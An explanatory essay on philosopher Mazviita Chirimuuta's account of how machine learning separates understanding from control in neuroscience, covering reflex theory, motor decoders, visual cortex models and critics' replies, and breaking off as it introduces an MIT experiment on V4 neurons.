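# Mazviita Chirimuuta on engineering, control and understanding in neuroscience

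## How control became part of the aim of neuroscience

Mazviita Chirimuuta is a philosopher of neuroscience at the University of Edinburgh. She earned a doctorate in vision science at Cambridge in 2004 and then held research posts in perceptual psychology and in philosophy. Her book *The Brain Abstracted*, which MIT Press published open access in 2024, won the 2025 Lakatos Award, a prize in the philosophy of science. The selectors praised her grasp of the history and current practice of neuroscience (LSE, *Mazviita Chirimuuta wins the 2025 Lakatos Award!*, 2025).

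In *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta (2024) argues that modern science has long combined the aims of understanding nature and controlling it, and that machine learning is now separating them in the study of the brain. She does not say that neuroscientists have given up on understanding. She describes three possibilities and finds some merit in each, but declines to predict which will occur. Neuroscience may break with its past, it may continue as researchers turn to different theoretical questions, or it may intensify habits that science already had.

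### Neurons, models and decoders

The human brain has around 85 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's response is the change in its spiking when something happens, such as an edge of light passing before an animal's eyes or the animal reaching for food. The response differs a little each time, so experimenters usually repeat the event and average the responses.

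An encoding model predicts a neuron's response from a stimulus or an intended movement. A decoder infers a movement, a stimulus or speech from recorded neural activity. Either can be a short equation or an artificial neural network (ANN), a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training on data.

Chirimuuta studied these models as a student. The theory she learned treated cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, as simple filters, each tuned to edges of a certain width and orientation. For part of her doctorate, she tested whether a model built from such filters could predict people's judgements when they looked at ordinary black-and-white photographs. She recalls that the results were mixed, and that she was puzzled that such drastically simplified models had any chance of summarising a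 whole visual system.

### The engineering orientation

Researchers who take an engineering orientation towards the brain judge research by what it lets people predict and bring about, and treat insight into why it works as optional. In her preface, Chirimuuta contrasts a data-driven version of this approach with a classical one. Classical researchers look for a few simple, intelligible principles beneath the brain's complexity, while engineers fit a flexible model to a very large set of recordings and keep it if its predictions hold. She illustrates the contrast with the dispute between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Peter Norvig over statistical models of language.

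Chirimuuta does not side with the classical camp. She thinks the belief that nature is rational and simple underneath is essentially theological, and that scientists kept it long after they had dropped the theology. But she also calls it hubris to pursue interventions without even trying to understand what one is altering. On her account, control has been an aim of modern science from the start, but some researchers are now willing to pursue it without also seeking understanding.

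### Two aims joined

For the history, Chirimuuta relies on the historian Peter Dear, who describes modern science as a hybrid of two older enterprises. One was natural philosophy, the attempt to understand the world, which Greek, Roman and medieval Christian scholars pursued as contemplation, for the good it did the mind. The other, which Dear calls instrumentality, was the practical work of getting things done, and it belonged to craftsmen. Social rank helped keep the two apart, because learned people did not want to resemble manual workers. In the seventeenth century, writers such as Francis Bacon and René Descartes began to ask for knowledge that gave power over things, and natural philosophers began to describe nature in terms of mechanical tools.

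People then came to justify each half of the hybrid by the other. They held that the techniques work because the theory behind them is true, and they believed the theory because the techniques work. In a passage quoted by a reviewer in American Scientist, Dear calls this belief an ideology and points out that it is circular.

The hybrid account is an alternative to the more familiar "cascade" view, on which pure research comes first and applications follow from it. Some cases fit the cascade view. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, published his theory of electromagnetism about two decades before Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves. In many other cases, the application came first. Craftsmen had lenses by the thirteenth century, but scholars began to theorize about them only in the sixteenth. Engineers built steam engines without a scientific theory of them, and Sadi Carnot wrote his 1824 treatise,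 the founding document of thermodynamics, out of a wish to improve those engines. These cases show that people can pursue either understanding or control without the other. Chirimuuta's later argument depends on this, because if the two necessarily went together, machine learning could not separate them.

She holds, though, that within science understanding and control are two aspects of one activity, linked by simplicity. A model with few parts is easy to grasp, and a researcher can use those same parts to work out where to intervene. In her precis of *The Brain Abstracted* for the Brains Blog, she compares scientific models to hands, which people use both to feel things and to move them. The two aims can therefore diverge once the most useful models are no longer simple.

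Chirimuuta's example of the cascade view in present-day neuroscience is the BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme that began in fiscal year 2014 after a presidential directive (Bader, Bingham and colleagues, 2025, *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience*). Jorgenson and colleagues (2015), in *The BRAIN Initiative*, call understanding how the brain works the overarching goal of neuroscience and expect that understanding to guide the diagnosis and treatment of brain disorders later. Chirimuuta objects that the research at the top of this cascade was never pure, because scientists who think they are only trying to understand the brain have already picked and shaped their objects of study in ways that make them easy to manipulate.

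That is a fair reading of the stated benefits, but a little hard on the programme. Jorgenson and colleagues also write that new technology has propelled neuroscience and that the lack of it has often held the field back, so they treat tools as a source of progress as well as a result of it. The advisers who planned the initiative listed seven priorities, including "Identifying Fundamental Principles" and "Demonstrating Causality", which generally requires intervening in the brain.

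### "What I have not made, I do not understand"

Researchers who work between neuroscience and AI like to quote the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." They usually take this to mean that you cannot claim to understand seeing until you can build something that sees, and that building it counts in favour of your theory.

Chirimuuta rewrites Feynman's line as "What I have not made, I do not understand." On her version, scientists understand things that people have made. They cannot understand the brain in its native complexity and can study it only through man-made stand-ins: an equation, a clump of tissue grown in a dish, an animal under tight experimental control, or an ANN. She takes the idea from the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who wrote in 1710 that the intelligible is precisely what is made. He thought people could therefore comprehend geometry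 and human society better than nature, which God had made. Feynman himself may have been closer to Vico than to his modern admirers, since on one account she cites, he was talking about re-creating the steps of a mathematical argument.

The two readings lead to different conclusions about machine vision. The deep networks that recognise objects in photographs descend from a highly idealised and partly false model of the visual cortex. On the usual reading of Feynman, their success suggests that the model was roughly correct about vision. Chirimuuta concludes only that people can build a very useful machine from a wrong account of the brain.

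Making something is clearly not enough for understanding it. Chirimuuta agrees, and quotes the vision scientist Horace Barlow, who observed that no designer of a complex machine would claim to understand everything about it. It is harder to say whether making is necessary. Astronomers understand the orbits of the planets rather well, though nobody made the planets. One could defend the slogan by saying that astronomers understand a model of the orbits, which somebody did make, but then "made" applies to every scientific theory and the slogan can hardly be false. A more substantial claim concerns how much the model leaves out. An astronomer can treat a planet as a point and lose little about its orbit, but Chirimuuta thinks that models of the brain leave out a great deal. She allows that Vico's principle may not suit every science.

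### Engineers' tools as theories of the brain

If people understand what they make, theories of the brain should follow inventions, and several did. In the 1930s Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist by training, tried to write equations for the nervous system directly, but biologists complained that his models were too unrealistic to be useful. In the following decades, members of the cybernetics movement instead built devices that did something a brain does, then used the mathematics of those devices as a first description of the brain. The British neurologist Grey Walter built small robots called "Tortoises" that sought out lights and avoided obstacles using a model nervous system with just two reflexes. Others proposed the digital computer as a model of memory. Chirimuuta argues that the theory that the brain computes could not have become dominant if engineers had not built electronic computers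 first.

Information theory has a similar history. Claude Shannon, an electrical engineer, developed it for the transmission of signals. If a source sends messages with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its average information per message is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits, so a source whose messages are easy to predict conveys little. Barlow applied this idea to vision. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to be about equally bright, so a raw image is repetitive, and he suggested that the early visual system might recode it to waste fewer spikes. He ranked a 1951 paper by Shannon among the greatest in psychology and neurology, although Shannon had no training in either.

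Predictive coding came from television. To save capacity, engineers had the transmitter predict each point's brightness from the points before it and send only the error. If the transmitter predicts that each point will match the last one, it sends the brightness values 100, 101, 101, 180 as 100, 1, 0, 79, and long uniform stretches of a picture use almost no capacity. Vision scientists were applying the scheme to neurons by 1982, and in 2015 Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin wrote that animals implement the engineers' algorithm. Some philosophers and neuroscientists now treat prediction as a general principle of perception and cognition.

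None of this makes the theories false. An eye may well send prediction errors to the brain, and it takes recordings to find out, whatever the idea's origin. What the history helps to explain is why a computational description of the brain comes so naturally to people who learned their trade on these tools. (Whether such descriptions are literally true is a further dispute.)

Reverse engineering also assumes that natural systems do not differ in kind from machines. It explains a natural system by treating it as a device and asking how its design lets it do its task. Descartes defended the practice in his *Principles* of 1644. He argued that someone who knows machinery can guess at the hidden parts of an unfamiliar machine from its purpose and a few visible parts, and he proposed to study natural bodies in the same way. This inference from machines to organs depends on his premise that artefacts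 differ from natural bodies only in having mechanisms that are mostly large enough to see.

Chirimuuta doubts that the brain is built like a machine. A clockwork toy can be taken apart into plain pieces of metal with no further works inside, but the brain's parts are themselves organised. A single synapse, the junction between two neurons, contains some 2,000 to 3,000 kinds of protein. A defender of reverse engineering could assume less than Descartes did. Natural selection shapes organs for tasks, so it makes sense to ask what an organ is for without assuming that it is built like a machine. This weaker premise justifies questions about function, but it doesn't guarantee that the hidden parts will resemble anything an engineer would have used.

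### The reflex theory

Neuroscientists went through one episode of this kind before they had computers. In *Reflex theory, cautionary tale*, Chirimuuta (2021) describes how many physiologists and psychologists in the early twentieth century believed that reflexes were the elements of all behaviour. In a reflex, a stimulus excites a sensory nerve, the excitation travels to the central nervous system, and a signal returns to a muscle or gland. Jacques Loeb, who worked mainly on invertebrates, held that science should derive complex phenomena from simple components, and he took reflexes to be the components of behaviour. Ivan Pavlov added learned reflexes, such as a dog salivating at the ticking of a metronome that has accompanied its food. He thought inborn and learned reflexes together accounted for everything an animal does.

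Physiologists had to work to produce this simplicity. They studied simple reflexes in animals after removing the cortex or the whole brain. Pavlov left his dogs' brains intact, but footsteps, a slammed door or a shadow crossing the room would spoil an experiment, so he had a special laboratory built in Petrograd to keep out such disturbances. Inside it, a stimulus reliably triggered a response, which made it easy to conclude that he had found a unit of behaviour that had been there all along.

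Pavlov's critics thought his experiments had created the simplicity he saw in reflexes. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein pointed out that even the knee jerk varies with posture and attention. Two of Pavlov's dogs, after repeated conditioning, fell into a kind of stupor and stopped giving the expected responses. When a reflex failed to appear, theorists said that something had inhibited it, often without independent evidence. The physiologist Charles Sherrington, a major contributor to the field, conceded that the simple reflex was "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction".

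The American behaviourist B. F. Skinner regarded a reflex as only an observed correlation between stimulus and response, so for him the question of whether reflexes really exist did not arise. He judged the concept by whether it helped anyone to control behaviour. Chirimuuta takes this defence of the concept seriously. She argues that if the aim is to produce chosen responses, the artificiality of the laboratory is no objection, and much of Goldstein's case does not apply.

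This attitude goes back to Loeb, who wanted to bring living things under human control and saw nothing privileged about their natural state. The historian Philip Pauly called it the "engineering ideal" in the title of his 1987 book, *Controlling Life: Jacques Loeb and the Engineering Ideal in Biology*. Chirimuuta draws on his book and quotes him at length on Loeb's influence, but her own term is "engineering approach to biology".

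The theory did badly even by Skinner's standard. Keller and Marian Breland, two of his former assistants, set out to train animals of many species for commercial shows. Methods that had worked in the laboratory kept failing because the animals' instincts interrupted the actions they had learned, and the Brelands concluded that studying animals' natural behaviour was necessary. Chirimuuta concludes that control achieved under artificial conditions may not survive outside them. We cannot infer from one theory, chosen because it failed, that current neuroscience will fail too, but the case gives us reason to ask how much of the simplicity in a simple-looking result about the brain was introduced by the experimenter.

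When neuroscientists record from around 100 neurons at once, they repeatedly find that about 10 variables are enough to describe the activity. Chirimuuta reports an explanation from Gao, Ganguli and their colleagues, who point out that the animals in these experiments were doing very simple tasks, and that a task with few variables limits how complicated the recorded activity can be. The finding therefore might not mean that the brain is simpler than it looks.

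## Predicting neural activity without understanding it

If simple tasks make brain activity look simpler than it is, a simple model that works in the laboratory may fail once an animal does something more natural. ANNs often succeed where such models fail. But Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that the models that best predict what neurons will do are also the ones from which scientists learn least about what the neurons are computing.

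### Why prediction is not enough

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that an oracle that correctly predicted the outcome of every experiment, but gave no hint of how, would not count as a scientific theory, because scientists could not grasp where its predictions came from. De Regt makes this more precise with a criterion of intelligibility, by which a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Werner Heisenberg introduced this idea in physics, and Feynman endorsed it.

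Chirimuuta applies the criterion to models of neurons. Suppose a model of a visual neuron adds up the light falling on one patch of the eye. Anyone who knows this can tell without calculating that more light on the patch will produce a stronger response. Intelligibility comes in degrees and depends on the training of the person using the model.

Gao and Ganguli point out that researchers know every connection in a trained ANN and everything that went into its training, yet still lack a meaningful understanding of how it works. Chirimuuta argues that a model can help people understand the brain only if it is intelligible, and that the most accurate models of neurons' responses are not intelligible. Her evidence comes from research on movement and vision.

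### Decoding movement

A neuron in the motor cortex typically fires fastest for movement in one direction, its preferred direction, and more slowly as the movement turns away from it. The standard approximation is

*f*ᵢ = *b*₀ + *m*ᵢ cos *θ*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the neuron's firing rate, *b*₀ is its baseline rate, *m*ᵢ is how strongly direction affects it, and *θ*ᵢ is the angle between its preferred direction and the intended movement.

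One such neuron is a poor guide to direction, so Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, combined the activity of many. In their population vector algorithm, each neuron contributes an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the change in the neuron's firing rate from baseline, and the arrow is reversed if the rate falls. The sum of the arrows gives the direction of movement.

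Suppose four neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and each has a baseline of 20 spikes per second and an *m* of 10. When the user intends to move at 45 degrees, the neurons preferring 0 and 90 fire at about 27 spikes per second and the other two at about 13, so each differs from its baseline by about 7. The arrows add up to 14 along the 0-degree axis and 14 along the 90-degree axis, so the decoded direction is correctly 45 degrees. With a fifth neuron that also prefers 0 degrees, the total along the 0-degree axis rises to 21, the total along the 90-degree axis stays at 14, and the decoded direction drops to about 34 degrees.

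The error arises because the algorithm assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread, but in the motor cortex they are not. Even so, researchers used this kind of model to decode movement for nearly three decades. It worked partly because users can correct the error themselves. Someone moving a cursor sees it veer towards 0 degrees and learns to aim further away from 0. In this example, aiming at about 56 degrees would send the cursor at 45. The brain can learn this correction because the bias, unlike random noise, is the same every time.

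Koyama, Chase and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of brain-computer interface decoding algorithms in open-loop and closed-loop control*, found this pattern when they compared nine decoders. When they reconstructed movements from stored recordings, assuming that directions were evenly spread had a large effect on performance. When subjects controlled the cursor live, they compensated for the resulting bias, and the biggest remaining difference between decoders was how they smoothed the cursor's path.

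The Kalman filter, which Wu and colleagues brought to this field in 2006, improves the smoothing. It uses two linear equations:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *w*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *Cx*ₜ + *q*ₜ

Here *x* is the state of the cursor, such as its velocity, *y* is the neural activity, and *w* and *q* are random noise. At each step, the filter predicts the cursor's next state from its current one, compares the neural activity implied by that prediction with the activity it receives, and partly corrects the prediction. A stray burst of spikes therefore disturbs the cursor less. In *Distinct neural representations during a brain–machine interface and manual reaching task*, for example, monkeys steered a cursor through such a filter, which received spike counts from 10 to 20 recording units every 100 milliseconds.

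An ANN decoder does not rely on the linear assumptions. Its designers train it on neural activity paired with movements, without needing a hypothesis about what the neurons encode. In 2012, David Sussillo and colleagues found that a recurrent network, an ANN with feedback loops, got the cursor to its targets faster than a Kalman filter did. In *Making brain-machine interfaces robust to future neural variability* (2016), Sussillo, Stavisky and colleagues used a large store of past recordings to train a network that could cope with changes in the neurons from day to day. A linear decoder tends to fit such varied data badly. The network beat the best Kalman filter of the time on speed, accuracy and robustness, but nobody could predict how faster firing in a given neuron would alter the movement, as they can from the arrows of a population vector.

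Designers have since moved further in this direction. *SPINT* (2025) presents a decoder built on a transformer, the kind of ANN used in large language models, whose output does not depend on the order in which the recorded neurons are listed. It therefore has to infer each neuron's contribution from the activity itself, rather than keep a fixed preferred direction for, say, the neuron on channel 7. This should help when an electrode starts picking up a different neuron, but it leaves researchers without even a list of preferred directions to inspect.

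The unscented Kalman filter falls between linear decoders and trained networks. It allows for a curved relationship between firing and movement, but researchers still write that relationship down. *Unscented Kalman Filter for Brain-Machine Interfaces* used a quadratic formula and reported better control than earlier linear decoders. In *An Improved Unscented Kalman Filter Based Decoder for Cortical Brain-Machine Interfaces*, monkeys took 1.56 seconds on average to reach a target with a newer version, against 1.73 with a refined linear filter. Most of that gain came from one of the two animals, and the monkeys took 2.05 seconds with another version of the unscented filter, so a nonlinear decoder is not automatically better. A quadratic formula is harder to understand than a cosine but far easier than a trained network, which fits Chirimuuta's view that intelligibility comes in degrees.

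Some experimenters choose intelligibility over performance. *Uniform and Non-uniform Perturbations in Brain-Machine Interface Task Elicit Similar Neural Strategies* uses the population vector even though other decoders had given smoother control. The experimenters wanted to measure how neurons changed their tuning, and such changes are harder to see with the other decoders.

Decoding is weaker evidence for Chirimuuta's argument than it first appears. She assumes that a model predicts better because it represents more accurately what the neurons compute. But Koyama and colleagues showed that live control of a cursor also depends on how well the user adapts and how smoothly the cursor moves. A network that gets the cursor to its target sooner may therefore be a better tool without describing the motor cortex more accurately. Her visual case avoids this problem because the models predict recorded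 responses, with no user adapting to the models.

### Predicting visual responses

The filters that Chirimuuta studied as a student were models of "simple cells" in the primary visual cortex. A linear-nonlinear model of such a cell multiplies the light at each point, *s*ᵢ, by a weight *w*ᵢ, which is positive where light excites the cell and negative where light inhibits it. It then adds up the results, and a function *g* turns the sum into a firing rate, for instance by replacing negative values with zero:

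*r* = *g*(Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

Such models predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but fail with photographs. A photograph contains many features at once. These excite neighbouring neurons, which change the response of the cell under study.

Experimenters had helped make the cells look simple. They anaesthetised the animals, showed them stimuli that excited one kind of cell at a time, and recorded from single neurons. They also used a numerical test that sorted cells into two groups, "simple" and "complex", although the cells' responses varied continuously. In her book, Chirimuuta calls the simple cell an ideal pattern, a simplified regularity based on neural data but partly created by experiment and analysis. She cites Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who argued in 2006 that the standard model accounted for only 15 percent of the behaviour of neurons in this area.

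Researchers first tried to repair the simple models. David Heeger's 1992 normalisation model, for example, divides each cell's response by the activity of its neighbours. These repairs helped, but the models still predicted responses to natural images poorly.

Convolutional networks, the ANNs behind much of modern machine vision, did better. In 2016, McIntosh and colleagues trained one on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of moving images, either natural scenes or white noise like the snow on an untuned television. A network trained only on noise made fairly good predictions for natural scenes, which earlier models could not do. Cadena and colleagues reported in 2019 that convolutional networks also outperformed the best earlier models of the primary visual cortex. The neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall, who had worked on the older kind of model, said of such methods that "maybe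 you're giving up an intuition about what's going on".

Chirimuuta writes that these networks have solved the problem of predicting responses to natural images. This claim is stronger than her evidence, because she ranks the models without reporting how much of the neurons' activity each one predicts, but her argument depends only on the ranking.

### Where the trade-off comes from

Several features made the older models intelligible. Researchers could draw them as wiring diagrams, which suggested how real neurons might connect. The models also included a hypothesis about what the neurons were doing, and they were roughly linear, so a change in the input had a proportional effect. Researchers could also see the whole function from input to output, and Chirimuuta adapts Kathleen Creel's term "functional transparency" to describe this advantage.

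An ANN can match a complicated nonlinear function because training adjusts a very large number of connection strengths, but the function exists only in those strengths. Chirimuuta argues that this complexity makes the network both accurate and hard to understand. She concludes that models of neural systems can be very intelligible or predictively accurate, but not both.

Chirimuuta accepts that better methods of analysis may make ANNs more intelligible, but thinks they will remain less intelligible than models written by hand. She doubts that anyone will find a way to write out the function inside a large trained network, and argues that doing so would make little difference. The equation would be nonlinear and have far more terms than those of older models, so a scientist looking at it could not foresee what changing one term would do.

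That conclusion is more modest than "not both". If scientists learned to foresee an ANN's typical results, the ANN would pass de Regt's test, even if an older model passed more easily. The trade-off would then be a difference of degree, and it might not matter much in practice.

Chirimuuta also considers the view that accurate prediction is all the understanding anyone needs. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that an explanation gives understanding by showing that an event was to be expected, and he regarded any further sense of comprehension as subjective. By that standard, a network that predicted every response would provide full understanding. She replies that scientists using it would know what to expect but not why the neurons compute this function rather than another. Scientists can ask, as Barlow did, whether a simple filter would save spikes, but they cannot ask this about a function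 they cannot see.

De Regt's criterion also partly answers the worry about subjectivity, since one can test whether a scientist foresees a model's results. He and his colleagues have begun to explore a benchmark for degrees of understanding in people and machines, according to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*.

Chirimuuta restricts her claim to encoding models and decoders in which the ANN's units do not stand for neurons and researchers use the network only because it can approximate almost any function. Networks whose layers are meant to mirror the anatomy of the visual system raise other questions. She expects the trade-off between accuracy and understanding wherever a system is complex and nonlinear and people need predictions outside controlled conditions, as they do in medicine. She does not think it holds throughout science, because some models are both accurate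 and easy to understand.

### Understanding from false models

Chirimuuta holds that although the older models are false, they provide more understanding than accurate ones. On a factive view, understanding requires true, or approximately true, beliefs about why something happens. Chirimuuta instead defends non-factive understanding, which a model can give without being strictly true. She argues that people can take in only so much detail. A model that copied every detail of the brain would be as hard to comprehend as the brain, so a model that people can grasp has to omit some things and distort others. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such models "true enough" for certain purposes. Researchers kept using the population vector after tests had refuted its assumption about preferred directions, and Chirimuuta takes this as a sign that scientists do not always want the most realistic model.

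A factivist could answer that the simple models contain some truth. Many motor neurons do fire faster for some directions than for others, and perhaps that fact provides the explanation. Engineers may also have kept the population vector because it was convenient, which would show that it was useful but not that it gave understanding.

Chirimuuta (2022), in *Ideal patterns and non-factive understanding*, considers a related objection, that a model without the distortions would give factive understanding if someone had one. She argues that Angela Potochnik's account, which is also non-factivist, is vulnerable here because of its view of what exists. Potochnik holds that models represent real causal patterns, which are there whether or not anyone studies them, so a critic can ask for a more accurate model of the same pattern. This request makes less sense for an ideal pattern, because the experimenters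 helped to make it and there is no original independent of their work for a model to copy.

This reply suits the simple cell but does not fit easily with the 2020 argument. There, Chirimuuta grants for the sake of argument that neurons really compute some function and that ANNs come closer to it than simple models do, though she rejects this elsewhere.

### Is the trade-off a "bogeyman"?

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Barnaby Crook and Lena Kästner, philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, say they think the worry is misplaced. They accept that simple models are easier to understand than complex ones, but argue that for neuroscientists a model is only a means to understanding the brain. Scientists draw on many models at once, along with diagrams, data and written explanations, so no single model has to be both accurate and easy to grasp. Partly understanding a difficult model may teach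 them more about the brain than completely understanding an easy one.

Crook and Kästner give the example of a system with five interacting factors. Bob predicts its behaviour by adding two numbers, which he does perfectly, but his predictions are poor. Alice has a model with all five factors, each with its own weight. She sometimes mixes up the weights and always leaves out the fifth factor, but she predicts better than Bob. They conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the system better.

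This example shows little about ANNs. Alice's model is a short weighted sum that she can almost work out in her head, so it would easily pass de Regt's test, while a large ANN may have millions of weights. The only evidence that Alice understands more is that she predicts better, and the oracle example was meant to show that better prediction is not enough for understanding.

Their distinction between understanding a model and understanding the brain is more damaging. Chirimuuta's case studies show at most that no single model is both highly intelligible and highly accurate, but she concludes that better prediction will not improve our understanding of the brain. That does not follow if scientists can use an accurate ANN to discover something they can then state in simpler terms.

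The philosopher Emily Sullivan has also argued that the opacity of ANNs does not stop them from providing scientific understanding. She points to what she calls link uncertainty, which Crook and Kästner describe as a lack of clarity about how a model's internal structure relates to the phenomenon. In her book, Chirimuuta replies that Sullivan seems to ignore scientists' concerns and neglect the differences between machine learning and traditional modelling. The reply is brief, and scientists can be wrong about what their models offer. But link uncertainty is a real difficulty in Chirimuuta's own cases. Tests on new images can show that a network's predictions match a neuron's responses, but not that anything inside the network corresponds to anything in the brain, a correspondence its builders never intended.

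The best evidence for Crook and Kästner's side comes from research into how trained networks work internally. Cammarata and colleagues studied the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an ANN that classifies images. These detectors involve more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers found that they carry out a simple algorithm, which could be described in a few sentences and rebuilt from scratch. In this case the function was simple enough to understand, although Chirimuuta had predicted that such a function would be too complicated to grasp even when written out. However, curve detection is only a small part of what InceptionV1 does, and the network wasn't designed to predict neural recordings.

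In 2023, Willeke and colleagues worked out which images would most strongly excite neurons in V4, a later visual area, in macaques. Some groups of neurons preferred eye-like shapes, and others preferred fur running in one direction or grid-like patterns. Single units in InceptionV1 had strikingly similar preferences, so the researchers proposed using the network to predict how V4 neurons encode boundaries between colours. Experimenters could then check these predictions in living animals. If the predictions hold up, an ANN will have led to a claim about the brain that people can understand without running the network. But the claim would only describe what certain neurons prefer, which is much less than the full function that predicts their responses.

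## Control as a test of understanding

Experimenters who find the image that most excites a V4 neuron learn what the neuron responds to, and they can use the image to make it fire when they choose. One could take this control as evidence that they understand the neuron, much as a cure can be evidence for a theory of what causes a disease. One could also treat control as a separate aim, which they have achieved whether or not they understand the neuron. A third view is that understanding a neuron means being able to control it.

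The futures Chirimuuta describes for neuroscience differ partly in which of these views prevails. If neuroscience breaks with its past, control becomes an aim separate from understanding. If researchers turn to new theoretical questions, they can keep using control as evidence for their theories. If machine learning intensifies existing scientific habits, scientists may come to equate understanding with control.

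### If the two aims separate

Chirimuuta adopts Dear's account of science as natural philosophy joined to practical technique. She counts accurate prediction as a major part of technique. If the most predictive models of the brain yield little understanding, some people could keep building them as technology while others looked for understanding elsewhere, and neither group would be doing science in the older sense. John von Neumann foresaw something similar when he told an audience of neurophysiologists that the builders of automata would soon be as helpless before their machines as people are before complex natural phenomena.

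Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, defend much of this change. Neuroscientists used to collect a small amount of data in tightly controlled experiments and look for a simple underlying model. They knew they had sampled only a few of the conditions a brain encounters, but hoped that the right model would extrapolate to the rest. Hasson and colleagues think the failure of such models outside the laboratory shows that this hope was mistaken. They propose sampling a wide range of conditions densely and fitting a model with a great many adjustable parameters to the data.

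Suppose a researcher measures a visual neuron's response to faint patterns, with contrasts between 5 and 15 percent, and finds that it rises in a straight line. The line is a simple theory, but it predicts badly at 80 percent contrast because the neuron's firing rate has a limit and its response levels off. With measurements at every few percent from 0 to 100, the researcher wouldn't need a theory to predict the response at 47 percent. Any smooth curve that follows the points would do, since there are measurements on both sides. A direct-fit model does the same with far more variables. Hasson and colleagues compare direct fitting to evolution, which they describe as a blind fitting process that adapts organisms to their environment.

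Chirimuuta suggests, based on the failure of the older models, that the famous successes of science may have come from a limited range of systems that people could both understand and predict, and that scientists may have wrongly assumed the rest of nature was like that. She compares these systems to a heavily mined resource that may be running out. If so, science would have a limit, though technology might continue well beyond it.

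Part of this conclusion follows from defining science as the union of two pursuits. By that definition, a field that separates them stops being science even if nobody in it loses any knowledge. Chirimuuta also suggests, more substantially, that few systems allow both understanding and accurate prediction. She cites discussions of this trade-off in statistics, psychology, molecular biology and meteorology, but the cases she examines closely are from neuroscience, so we can't yet tell how general the problem is.

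She also gives a reason to doubt that the separation would last. Researchers found all the major classes of psychiatric drug by chance, then developed theories from them, such as the hypothesis that the signalling chemical dopamine is involved in schizophrenia. As with the steam engine, the theory came after the technique. This could happen again with ANNs, although a drug is an unusually convenient starting point because it is a single substance and researchers can ask what it binds to in the brain. There is no such obvious next question about a decoder with millions of weights, but when an image drives a neuron, researchers can look at the image and ask which of its features matter.

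### If understanding moves to learning

Hasson and colleagues still look for general principles. They no longer expect a short formula for what the brain computes, but they want to find the "design specifications" that brains and ANNs share. These are the network's architecture, the rule by which experience changes its connections, and the objective that learning serves. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* applies the idea to how animals learn to see. Although the models have millions of parameters, it proposes a principle that can be stated in one sentence: a newborn's visual system gradually fits itself to the way views follow one another in its surroundings.

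Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue for this change of target at more length. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what those lines do. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to them. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least so far, people have needed a compact description of a system in order to understand it.

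Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the difference with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, where any short set of rules leaves out a great deal that would improve play. They think recognising objects resembles Go, because what people know about objects comes from a complicated world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but nobody could work this out from a general principle. Researchers have tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even the compressed networks.

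Many neuroscientists still hope for a middle level of description, like the one physicists have for gases. Temperature and pressure are enough to predict how a gas will behave, even though nobody can track every atom in it. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works because the atoms are interchangeable and their past has no lasting effect on them. Each brain cell, by contrast, may be unique, and its state may depend on events as far back as the animal's birth. They accept that a compact model can work for a simple function such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, but not for recognising objects.

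Lillicrap and Kording are more hopeful about the rules of learning and the brain's basic anatomy, partly because human DNA holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits of information. This limit on what genes can contribute is very high. A network with 100,000 parameters, at 32 bits each, takes up only 3.2 million bits, and they consider that too complicated to understand. Their case therefore depends on their other points, that DNA is highly redundant, that most of it does not code for genes, and that most genes carry little information about the brain in particular.

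Control still has a role in this proposal, because Lillicrap and Kording treat useful intervention as a sign of understanding, as scientists did before, but look for it in how a network learns. They value a compact description because it gives them "leverage". Someone who knows a network's learning rule and architecture can build variants for new problems, but can do little beyond the original task with the trained weights alone. Lillicrap and Kording also complain that existing ways of analysing trained networks have not helped engineers improve those networks.

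Lillicrap and Kording explain how a network comes to work, but not why a given neuron responds as it does. That depends on the network's training data, which cannot be summarised. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the same difficulty by asking whether a description of vision would have to include the whole of ImageNet. Lillicrap and Kording concede that the processing itself may have no compact description, as do Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who look for explanations in the tasks that networks have to perform.

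Chirimuuta takes these proposals as good evidence that neuroscientists still want to understand the brain, but she calls them programmatic and does not assume they will succeed. She particularly doubts that learning will turn out to be the simple part. Engineers write a network's learning rule themselves and usually switch learning off when training ends. An animal learns while it acts, and its brain tissue never stops changing, so the clarity of the engineers' code is little evidence that the brain's own rules will be clear.

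### If control becomes the meaning of understanding

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT published the central experiment for the last future Chirimuuta describes in *Science* in 2019. They used an artificial neural network (ANN) trained to recognise objects on more than a million labelled images. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they showed the same images to animals and to the network, then used the responses to match recorded V4 neurons with parts of the network, 5 to 40 neurons at a time.

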